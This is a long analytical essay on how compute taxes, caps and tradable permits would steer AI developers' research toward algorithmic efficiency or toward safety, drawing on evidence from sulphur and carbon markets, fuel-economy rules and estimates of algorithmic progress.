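The firms in the market filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period, about 84 more than they would have without the market. That is an increase of 36% (95% confidence interval: 20% to 69%). Their other patents rose by about 2%, so the low-carbon research did not displace other work.

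The effect on low-carbon patenting across Europe was tiny. If every firm in the market responded like the matched ones, the market produced 183 extra patents, less than 1% of all low-carbon patents filed at the European Patent Office in those years and about 2% of the surge in such patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also studied 12,000 likely suppliers and buyers of low-carbon technology and found no convincing evidence that the market had affected them.

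The effect was probably small because the carbon price was low. Permits cost about €10 a tonne on average between 2005 and 2009, and their price was close to zero for much of that period. Even if producers had passed on the whole cost, industrial energy prices would have risen by only about 5%. Evidence from the 1970s energy crisis suggests that such a rise increases the share of patents for saving energy by less than 2%.

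Later work suggests a larger role for the price. In 2023, *The effect of carbon price on low carbon innovation* linked a $1 rise in firms' expected carbon price to 1.4% more low-carbon patents two years later. The estimate covers all firms in the participating countries, so it includes responses that a comparison of firms inside and outside the market would miss. If it also holds for larger changes, a lasting $20 rise would mean roughly 30% more low-carbon patents.

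Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* finds that regulated British firms increased their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20 to 30% but adopted little existing technology. In earlier American permit markets, by contrast, firms met the caps mostly with techniques they could already buy and developed very little that was new. How firms respond to permits seems to depend a good deal on what cheap options they already have.

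### How past research directs new research

All of these studies measure how research responds while a policy is in force. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, a 2012 paper by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, uses a model to explain why the effect can outlast the policy. Researchers in the model improve either a clean technology or a dirty one. The scarcer technology attracts them with its higher price. But they also earn more by improving the technology with the larger market, and an advanced technology is easier to build on. When the two technologies are close substitutes, market size and past knowledge outweigh scarcity.

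Suppose customers spend $90 billion a year on petrol cars and $10 billion on electric ones, and a research project can raise the value of either kind by 10%. The project is worth $9 billion a year for petrol cars and $1 billion for electric cars. So firms work on petrol cars, which improve and extend their lead. A government can reverse this with a carbon tax and subsidies for research on electric cars. Once electric cars have the larger market, firms will keep improving them without help. The longer the government waits, the more the switch costs, because petrol cars get further ahead every year.

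Philippe Aghion and four colleagues tested this on the car industry in 2016. They collected patents from 80 countries and separated those for clean technology (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) from those for dirty technology (combustion engines). Fuel taxes differ between countries and each firm sells in its own mix of countries, so firms faced different fuel prices. Firms that faced higher prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms with many combustion patents also tended to keep producing them, while firms with a history of clean patents, or with many inventors of clean technology around them, tended to keep patenting clean technology.

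For AI, this argument applies best to research on methods that could replace today's, such as a safer way of building models that performs as well as the present one. Once such a method had most of the market, commercial research would keep improving it. Most safety techniques are more like scrubbers. A better monitoring model is added to a capable AI agent and doesn't reduce the market for more capable agents. Early support would still leave behind trained people and useful tools, but developers would have less reason to continue the work after it ended.

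### What car makers did with better engines

Research can also succeed but serve a purpose the regulator did not intend. American cars are the clearest example, and their fuel-economy rules come closest of these policies to limiting an input. Since 1978, each car maker has had to meet a minimum average miles per gallon across the cars it sells. The rule limits the fuel used per mile, but not a car's weight or power.

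The standard for passenger cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985 and then stopped rising. Petrol also became 30% cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, asked what happened to engineering progress over this period. He used data on nearly every model of car and light truck sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 entries in all. For passenger cars, one version of his estimate is

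ln(mpg) = T − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) − 0.05 ln(torque) + other features

Here mpg means miles per gallon, and torque is the engine's turning force. A car that is 10% lighter, for instance, goes about 4% further on a gallon. For each year, T measures technical progress since 1980, meaning how much further a car of the same weight and power can go on a gallon.

By 2006, T had risen enough to increase fuel economy by nearly 60%, but actual fuel economy rose by only 15%. Over the same years, the average vehicle became 26% heavier and its horsepower rose by 107%, MIT News reported.

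Carmakers used much of their technical progress to make cars more powerful and heavier rather than to save fuel. The average passenger car on offer had 111 horsepower and did 22.9 miles per gallon in 1980. In 2006 it had 247 horsepower and did 27.1, but it would have done about 36 with the weight and power of 1980. By Knittel's formula, the extra horsepower alone reduced fuel economy by about 19%, and the extra weight by about 5%. Buyers were also moving from cars to light trucks, which went from about 20% of sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004. Trucks had a separate, lower standard, so the average standard for all vehicles sold barely changed after 1983.

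Regulation may still have affected engineers. Progress in passenger cars averaged 3.5% a year while the standard was rising in the early 1980s, compared with 1.9% over the whole period. Petrol was also expensive in those years, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Knittel found the link with petrol prices more robust, but he had only 26 yearly observations and warned against reading too much into them. His 60% figure describes what was technically possible, not what people would have bought under a stricter rule.

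Engineers kept making engines more efficient after the pressure to save fuel eased, and car makers used the gains to sell more powerful cars. A developer under a compute cap is in a similar position, with compute in place of fuel and capability in place of horsepower.

In one respect the AI case is worse. Carbon emissions depend on the fuel a car burns, so a fuel-economy standard held down emissions per mile even as cars became faster. A compute cap limits the computation used, but the risk comes from a model's capabilities, which more efficient algorithms can increase without using more compute.

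### From power stations to AI developers

A power company has no reason to install a scrubber unless a law requires it or a price on pollution makes it worthwhile, so nearly all research on scrubbers depends on policy. Drivers will pay for a better engine even without such policies. Algorithmic efficiency is like the engine, because a developer that needs less compute for the same result saves money or sells a better product. A compute tax would strengthen an incentive that is already very strong. Many safety techniques are more like the scrubber. Paying for them could make a larger proportional difference, because the market now pays so little for them.

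The scrubber comparison works best for safety work that prevents harm to third parties, such as controls on dangerous biological knowledge, and doesn't fit work that customers already pay for, such as training on human feedback.

AI developers would probably respond faster than power companies. A scrubber takes years to design and build, and even under the European carbon market, patents increased about two years after firms changed their expectations. A new training algorithm is software, so a developer can use it in its next model. Developers can also start work as soon as a bill seems likely to pass, as the sulphur inventors apparently did. If a government based a compute cap on last year's algorithms, new ones might make the cap outdated before it took effect.

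The low prices in the sulphur and carbon markets are a less certain guide to the price of compute permits. Permit prices fell in those markets partly because firms found unexpectedly cheap ways to pollute less. If developers find cheap ways to use less compute, each unit of compute becomes more valuable to them and they may want more of it, so the price of a compute permit could rise.

Researchers repeating the patent studies for AI would find few patents to count because leading developers keep many of their best algorithms secret. They could instead measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Chinese laboratories working under US chip export controls provide some evidence of how developers respond when compute is scarce. Safety research has no such simple measure, so a regulator could track algorithmic efficiency month by month and still not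 know whether its policy had led developers to do more safety research.

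## Working out what a compute tax and a compute cap reward

A developer that discovers a better algorithm can build a more capable system, spend less on compute, or do some of both. Simple algebra shows how much the discovery is worth to the developer under a tax and under a cap. This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the developer's revenue depends only on effective compute.

### What a small gain is worth

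Write the revenue as v(A × C), where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. Each unit of compute costs a market price *m* plus a tax *t*, so the developer earns

profit = v(A × C) − (m + t) × C

The developer buys compute until one more unit would bring in only what it costs, which is m + t. Now suppose that A rises by 1%. Effective compute also rises by 1%, just as it would if the developer had 1% more compute, and the developer values that much extra compute at its full price. So

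value of a 1% gain in A = 1% × C × (m + t)

After a small gain, the developer may also change how much compute it buys, but that change adds almost nothing to profit because the last unit it bought was barely worth its price.

Under a cap, the developer wants more compute than the law allows. One more unit would bring in more revenue than its market price, and the difference is the cap's scarcity value. If developers can trade permits, this is the price of a permit. The formula is the same as under a tax, with the scarcity value in place of the tax. If the tax and the cap are equally stringent, one more unit would bring in the same revenue under either, so the scarcity value equals the tax and a small gain in efficiency is worth the same under both.

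Suppose a developer pays $500 million a year for compute and another $500 million in tax, a rate of 100%. An algorithm that is 10% more efficient is worth about $100 million a year to it. Without the tax, and with the same compute use, the algorithm would be worth about $50 million. If the research to develop it costs $70 million, the tax makes that research profitable.

A cap that applies separately to each developer raises the reward for efficiency only for developers that reach it. If the law limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, a company whose largest run uses a hundredth of that gets no extra reward. A tax raises the reward for small and large developers alike.

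### The same developer before the tax

The $50 million comparison holds compute use fixed, but a tax makes a developer use less compute. The size of the drop depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand is elastic if this number is above one and inelastic if it is below one.

In the example, the 100% tax doubles the price of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, the developer used about 1.4 times as much compute before the tax as after it. With an elasticity of 2, it used four times as much.

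| Elasticity of demand | Compute bill before the tax | Value of a 10% gain before the tax | Value of a 10% gain after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $707 million | $71 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

The reward for efficiency is proportional to the developer's total spending on compute, including the tax. If demand for compute is inelastic, the tax raises that total and so encourages research on efficiency. If demand is elastic, the developer cuts its compute use so much that the total falls, and research on efficiency becomes less profitable. An equally stringent cap has the same effect in each case.

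### What the developer gains from safety

Suppose that, before any tax, the same developer expects accidents to cost it $20 million a year in lawsuits and lost customers. A safety technique that halves the expected harm is worth $10 million a year to it. A compute tax or cap does not raise this value, just as a tax on coal would give the mills no reason to buy filters.

Both instruments can even reduce the reward for safety research. A developer that uses less compute builds less capable systems and expects less harm from them, so it gains less from preventing the harm that remains. If harm is proportional to effective compute, the technique is worth about $7 million after the tax with an elasticity of 0.5, and $2.5 million with an elasticity of 2. The smaller systems still make the public safer.

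The incentives are even worse for safety techniques that need compute. A monitoring model that uses 5% of the developer's compute costs $25 million at market prices and $50 million with the tax. Under the cap, it takes up 5% of the allowance, which the developer could have used for something worth $50 million. A safety technique that saves compute becomes more profitable, but the added profit comes only from the compute it saves.

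### Taxing tokens instead of operations

The government can weaken the reward for efficiency by taxing something other than operations. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell, mainly to replace the revenue that governments will lose if AI displaces workers. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If the company later halves the operations this takes, it would owe half as much under a tax on operations but the same amount under a tax on tokens.

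Irwin and colleagues consider this an advantage because the website replaces the same amount of human work as before. It also affects the direction of research, because under a token tax, a company that needs fewer operations per token saves only the market price of the operations it no longer needs. The 10% gain in the example is therefore worth $50 million again.

This works only if the tax is a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues also describe it as a percentage of the price, and in that form the tax would shrink as better algorithms made tokens cheaper. Companies also choose how to divide text into tokens, and Irwin and colleagues expect the tax to make them use fewer tokens for the same text. That would reduce the tax a company owes without changing what its model can do.

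### What a large gain does to capability

The tax and the cap reward small efficiency gains equally but lead to different results after large ones. In a simple example, the market price of compute is zero, the tax is 1 per unit, and the developer starts with an efficiency of 1 and uses 1 unit of compute. The equally stringent cap is therefore 1 unit. The developer's algorithms then become three times as efficient.

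Under the tax, a unit of effective compute costs a third of what it did before. With an elasticity of 2, the developer buys nine (3²) times as much effective compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys about 1.7 (√3) times as much. Under the cap, the developer still has 1 unit of physical compute, so its effective compute triples at either elasticity.

| After efficiency triples | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
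|---|---|---|
| Physical compute under the tax | 3 | 0.58 |
| Effective compute under the tax | 9 | 1.7 |
| Effective compute under the cap | 3 | 3 |
| Developer's gain under the tax | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Developer's gain under the cap | 1.46 | 0.67 |

The developer gains more under the tax in both columns. It could have kept using 1 unit of compute, paid the same tax as before, and gained the same amount as under the cap. It does better by adjusting its compute, buying two more units when demand is elastic and saving the tax on 0.42 of a unit when demand is inelastic. The tax therefore always rewards a large breakthrough at least as much as the cap does.

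Whether a tax or a cap limits capability better depends on the elasticity of demand. If demand is elastic, the cap limits capability better than a tax fixed in advance, although effective compute still triples. If demand is inelastic, the tax limits it better, but a positive market price for compute narrows the difference. If that price equaled the tax, the developer would use less than its whole allowance, and its effective compute under the cap would grow to about 2.4 times its original level instead of tripling.

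*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack post by felipecalerof, argues that a fixed tax restrains developers less as AI becomes more valuable, because they are willing to pay more. A cap still restrains them, but better chips and algorithms build up an "overhang", the gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. As the overhang grows, more actors can afford to exceed the cap and each gains more by doing so, which makes the cap harder to enforce.

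Some algorithms improve efficiency more at one scale than another, which the analysis so far ignores. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates algorithms that help even very small models from those whose benefits appear only as compute grows. Epoch AI's essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An algorithm that helps only above the cap is of no use to a developer until the cap rises. Under a tax, the developer could still buy enough compute to use it. A cap therefore favours research on algorithms that work at a modest scale. It might also prevent large experiments that researchers need, though Barnett finds in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

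### When better algorithms make permits dearer

Filters made the mills' permits cheaper, but a better algorithm can make compute permits either cheaper or dearer.

In the example, suppose that every developer has the same breakthrough and that the government has issued one permit per developer. Each unit of compute now produces three times as much effective compute, which by itself would make a permit more valuable. But developers also have three times as much effective compute, so an additional unit is worth less to them. With an elasticity of 2, the value of an additional unit falls by a factor of 1.73. Three divided by 1.73 is also 1.73, so the permit price rises by 73%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value falls by a factor of nine, and the permit price drops to a third of its previous level. The price stays the same only if the elasticity is one.

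Calel describes both possibilities in pollution markets, for innovations that produce more output per unit of input without changing the emissions per unit of input. Better algorithms fit this description if the law counts every operation as one unit of "emissions". Depending on how much firms expand, such an innovation can shift the demand for permits up or down, or up at some prices and down at others. When it raises demand at every price, the price of permits discourages firms from adopting it, and more so as the price rises. The row with an elasticity of 2 in the earlier table shows the same effect.

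Developers with different customers could push the permit price in opposite directions. A company that sells coding agents might buy more permits when it gets a better algorithm, raising the price. That would give a translation service, whose customers need only so much translation, more reason to economise on compute.

In Montero's model, a firm's research lowered the permit price, which helped its rival. If demand for compute is elastic, a large developer's breakthrough would instead raise the price its rivals pay for permits. Harming its rivals would give the developer a further reason to do the research.

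### How elastic is the demand for compute?

Rebound is extra use of something that occurs because a better technology has made it cheaper or more productive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes two degrees of rebound. In partial rebound, the extra use offsets only part of the saving, so total use still falls. In backfire, which requires elastic demand, total use rises, as William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s when more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal consumption.

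Hull and Sattath study whether Bitcoin miners would use less electricity if their computations were also useful for something else, such as AI. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for that computation, so they looked for estimates from cloud computing. One study estimated it at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. More recent work found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and another study found about 0.5. These estimates fall on both sides of one, and they describe customers who rent ordinary servers more than companies that train frontier models.

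For language models, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run price elasticities just above one. They call these estimates preliminary and conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect. Demand for one seller's models responds more strongly to that seller's price than total demand responds to a general fall in prices, because customers can switch between sellers. Over a longer period, though, customers can find new uses for cheap AI, so their response to lower prices may grow.

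*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) divides the elasticity into a moderate "scale effect", in which cheaper tokens attract more business, and a change in how intensively AI products use computation, which the paper treats as the main driver. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the second part to be large. A reasoning model can use extra compute to think for longer, search more options or correct its own work. As long as this keeps improving the answers, demand for compute has no natural saturation point.

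Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* covers the longest record. Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms also improved rapidly. Epoch AI suggests two reasons why better algorithms would increase spending. They make large training runs more lucrative, because a developer gets more capability from the same compute. They also let customers afford more and better AI, which can replace other inputs such as human labour.

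This record shows that better algorithms need not reduce spending on compute, but not how much of the increase they caused, because chips were also improving and investors were becoming more optimistic about AI. Epoch AI also points out that demand can change. Computing hardware grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy as markets became saturated. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms would reduce spending on compute if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, but spending could rise for much longer if AI can automate most remote work.

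The evidence fits an elasticity above 1 for frontier developers over several years, and closer to 1 for everyday use over a few months. If so, a regulator worried about the most capable systems should expect a fixed compute tax to lose effectiveness faster than a cap.

### A race in which developers buy safety too

Developers also compete with each other, and they may fear a disaster for their own sake. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. With slightly different letters from theirs, performance P and safety S are

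P = b × (compute spent on performance)^β

S = a × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ P^θ

The constants *a* and *b* measure how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. If β is 0.5, four times as much compute doubles performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to keep a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves S. If θ is negative, performance and safety rise together, as they might for self-driving cars if customers refuse to buy unsafe ones.

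S is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. Odds of 4, or four to one, mean an 80% chance. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers with odds of 4 give the world a 64% chance of safety. Call this chance σ. Each developer's expected payoff is

σ × (chance of winning) − (1 − σ) × d − r × (compute bought)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*. The price of compute is *r*, which a compute tax would raise.

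Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations by hand, so they used a computer to adjust each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer wanted to change. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this result at many combinations of parameter values but did not prove it. It also holds in a second version of the model, where only the winner can cause a disaster.

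The reason is easiest to see when a developer cuts both kinds of compute in the same proportion. Less compute for safety lowers S, but less compute for performance raises it, because a weaker system is easier to keep safe. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Halving all compute then has these effects on two developers that start with odds of 4:

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
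| Each developer's odds of safety | multiplied by 1.19 | multiplied by 0.84 |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster | rises from 64% to 68% | falls from 64% to 59% |

In the full model, developers may also change how they divide their compute, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict the effect of a particular tax.

The result implies that a compute tax can improve safety indirectly, but the effect depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They mention one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. If that pattern held generally, cheaper compute could make AI safer. But the experiment is weak evidence about much more capable systems, which could fail in different ways.

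The model also holds technology fixed, through the constants *a* and *b*, and Jensen and colleagues leave the accumulation of technology over time to later work. But a tax that makes developers economise on compute may also lead them to find better algorithms, which can undo the safety benefit the tax would have had with fixed technology. In the case with θ = 1.5, where halving compute improved the odds of safety, a 26% gain in algorithmic efficiency cancels the whole improvement if better algorithms help only with performance. If they help safety work just as much, algorithmic efficiency has to double to cancel it.

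Governments can also charge developers different prices, for example by exempting one from a compute tax, which works like a subsidy. In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can win the race while spending heavily on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued greater performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it.

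The effects of smaller subsidies are less predictable. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the less productive one, because close competition makes both cut corners. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is best. Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax that exempts smaller companies. Such an exemption could therefore make a race less safe if it brought those companies level with the leader.

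### Permits as a reward for efficiency

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits because they would reward efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi aim to reduce emissions from data centres and to help academics and small companies compete with firms that can afford vast amounts of compute. A small but efficient company could earn money by selling its spare permits.

Their system covers inference (running trained models for customers). They leave out training because they fear a general cap would harm research. A developer could respond by training a small model for longer, so that it needs less compute to run. The developer would then need fewer permits, and its training would still be uncapped.

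The proposal also rewards a different kind of efficiency from the A in the formulas. The government would give each company free permits in proportion to the number of operations it performs times a benchmark for the power each operation should need. Suppose a company receives 100 permits and uses all of them. If it buys chips that need half the power per operation, it can sell 50 permits a year until the government tightens the benchmark. If it instead finds an algorithm that needs half the operations per answer, it can sell 50 permits at first. But if the government bases later allocations on recent use, as the European carbon market does, the company will soon receive only 50, so the lasting reward goes to efficient hardware. A company that performs more operations also receives more permits, so the proposal doesn't firmly limit total compute.

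Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute when permits have a price. A model's error falls as 1/x^k, where *x* is the number of operations and *k* is a constant. A company that weighs this error against the cost of compute chooses

x = (k ÷ full price of an operation)^(1/(k + 1))

The full price is the ordinary cost plus the permit price, so the permit price acts just like a tax. If *k* is 1 and permits double the full price, the company performs about 29% fewer operations. But *k* stays fixed, so the proof shows only that companies use less compute with the algorithms they have, not that they invent better ones.

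The formula also rules out, by assumption, a rebound large enough to increase compute use. Its elasticity of demand is 1/(k + 1), which is always below one. When *k* is 1, the elasticity is 0.5, as in the right-hand column of the table on large gains. A company in this model always responds to a better algorithm by using less compute, because it wants only to reduce an error that is already approaching zero. The model leaves out the possibility that a more capable system wins new customers or takes on new kinds of work.

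Trading is also a problem if the purpose is to limit dangerous capability. felipecalerof points out that a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a firm emits it, but a computing operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used by a start-up. If frontier developers can pay the most, trading could move compute from harmless uses to the most dangerous ones without changing the total.

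Bornstein and Bedi think more competition has a safety benefit, because they worry about a few companies controlling very powerful AI. In the race that Jensen and colleagues describe, closer competition reduces safety when θ is high. These are different dangers, and a government that feared both would have to choose which to accept more of.

Bornstein and Bedi's main example of scarcity leading to efficiency is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. US export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and it responded with designs that activate only part of a model at a time and compress what the model keeps in memory. By their account, it matched frontier performance at a fraction of the usual cost. They call this growth by efficiency and think a much milder constraint could encourage it elsewhere. If a government had capped compute to hold back capability, the same response would defeat the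 cap's purpose. Scarcity may not be the only cause of such gains, since Bornstein and Bedi also report that Google, which faced no such limit on its chips, cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

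## Estimating how quickly better algorithms undo a training cap

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP because it fears a capability that would take 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms. The cap keeps developers from that capability only until their algorithms are 100 times as efficient.

### The life of a cap

If the dangerous capability now needs *G* times the capped compute, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the capability comes within the cap after

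T = ln G ÷ ln g years

| Compute the capability needs today | Threefold gain a year | Tenfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the cap | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

Even cutting the cap to a tenth of its level adds only 2.1 years to the time better algorithms take to undo it if efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows sixtyfold each year, the cut adds about seven months.

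Neither number in the formula is well known. Developers can forecast how well their next model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of text prediction (Mowshowitz 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The yearly gain also differs between companies. The cap fails first at the company with the best algorithms, which may well keep them secret.

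### From threefold to sixtyfold

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, or 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar yearly figures, a fourfold gain guessed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025 and a threefold gain found by a study of falling prices for open models.

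The high end of the estimates comes from Aaron Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher grouped models by capability and measured how fast the training compute needed to reach each level fell. His headline figure implies that the compute needed halves every two months, but the median gain across capability levels is only 16× per year. He expected a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Commenters objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the test questions.

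Scher measured catch-up, which means reaching a capability with less compute after someone else has reached it. A follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a cap applied to everyone, nobody would be allowed to train a stronger teacher. Developers pursuing a capability that no model has yet would then lose some of the sixtyfold rate, unless a developer outside the cap's reach trained the teacher.

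Epoch AI surveyed published estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and Epoch's best guess was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, a cap could delay a capability that needs 100 times the capped compute by 1.2 to 6.6 years. The estimates are poor because companies rarely disclose their training compute and because models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark. Ho's statistical model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training.

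Much of this progress may come from better data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, a gain of about 1.9 times a year.

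Better data undoes a compute cap just as a better algorithm does. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also think the new recipes mainly made larger training runs workable, which does little for a developer whose runs can't grow.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides a new kind of evidence, the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

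*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier pace and less than eight months at the later one.

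Loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, so this is not a sevenfold rise in the rate of algorithmic progress. A cap would stop the part of the fall that comes from added compute. In the LessWrong comment *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and put unused compute to work. Mowshowitz likewise notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code.

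Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining compute alone would not have counted the compute behind most of that difference.

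Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to loss instead. Such a limit would cover gains from better pretraining algorithms. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but lists drawbacks of using loss. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, a loss limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

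The fixed 10^26 FLOP threshold has already become less restrictive. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick (quoted on Simon Willison's blog) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would have allowed those models, even though they can do things the 2025 models could not.

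The yearly gain may also rise as AI systems take over more of the research. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback from better models to faster research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is getting stronger. Even a brief acceleration could undo a cap much sooner. If efficiency grows threefold in the first year, ninefold in the second and 81-fold in the third, a 100-fold gap closes after 2.3 years, compared with 4.2 years if it grows threefold every year.

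### Gains that appear only at scale

Most of these estimates assume that algorithmic efficiency is the same for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that it depends heavily on the size of the run. If they are right, a cap could remain effective for much longer than these estimates suggest.

One study began with a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

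Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies for the changes they could not test: a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Combined with the changes they did test, these give a total gain of about 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues found.

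They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes to look for the missing gains. The Transformer's lead grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical large training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
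|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both help mainly in large runs. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap might come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in the trends.

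On this account, much of what looked like steady invention came from developers training larger models, which benefited more from two old ideas. A cap that stops scaling would also stop this source of progress. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of perhaps 20 between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3 a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap would take 17 years to close. They conclude that limits on scaling, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers might also fail to recognise an algorithm that works only above the cap.

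The 17 years should not reassure a regulator much, because a cap at 10^26 FLOP would stop growth in training compute at a scale where the known improvements already work well and a new idea as good as the Transformer might work too.

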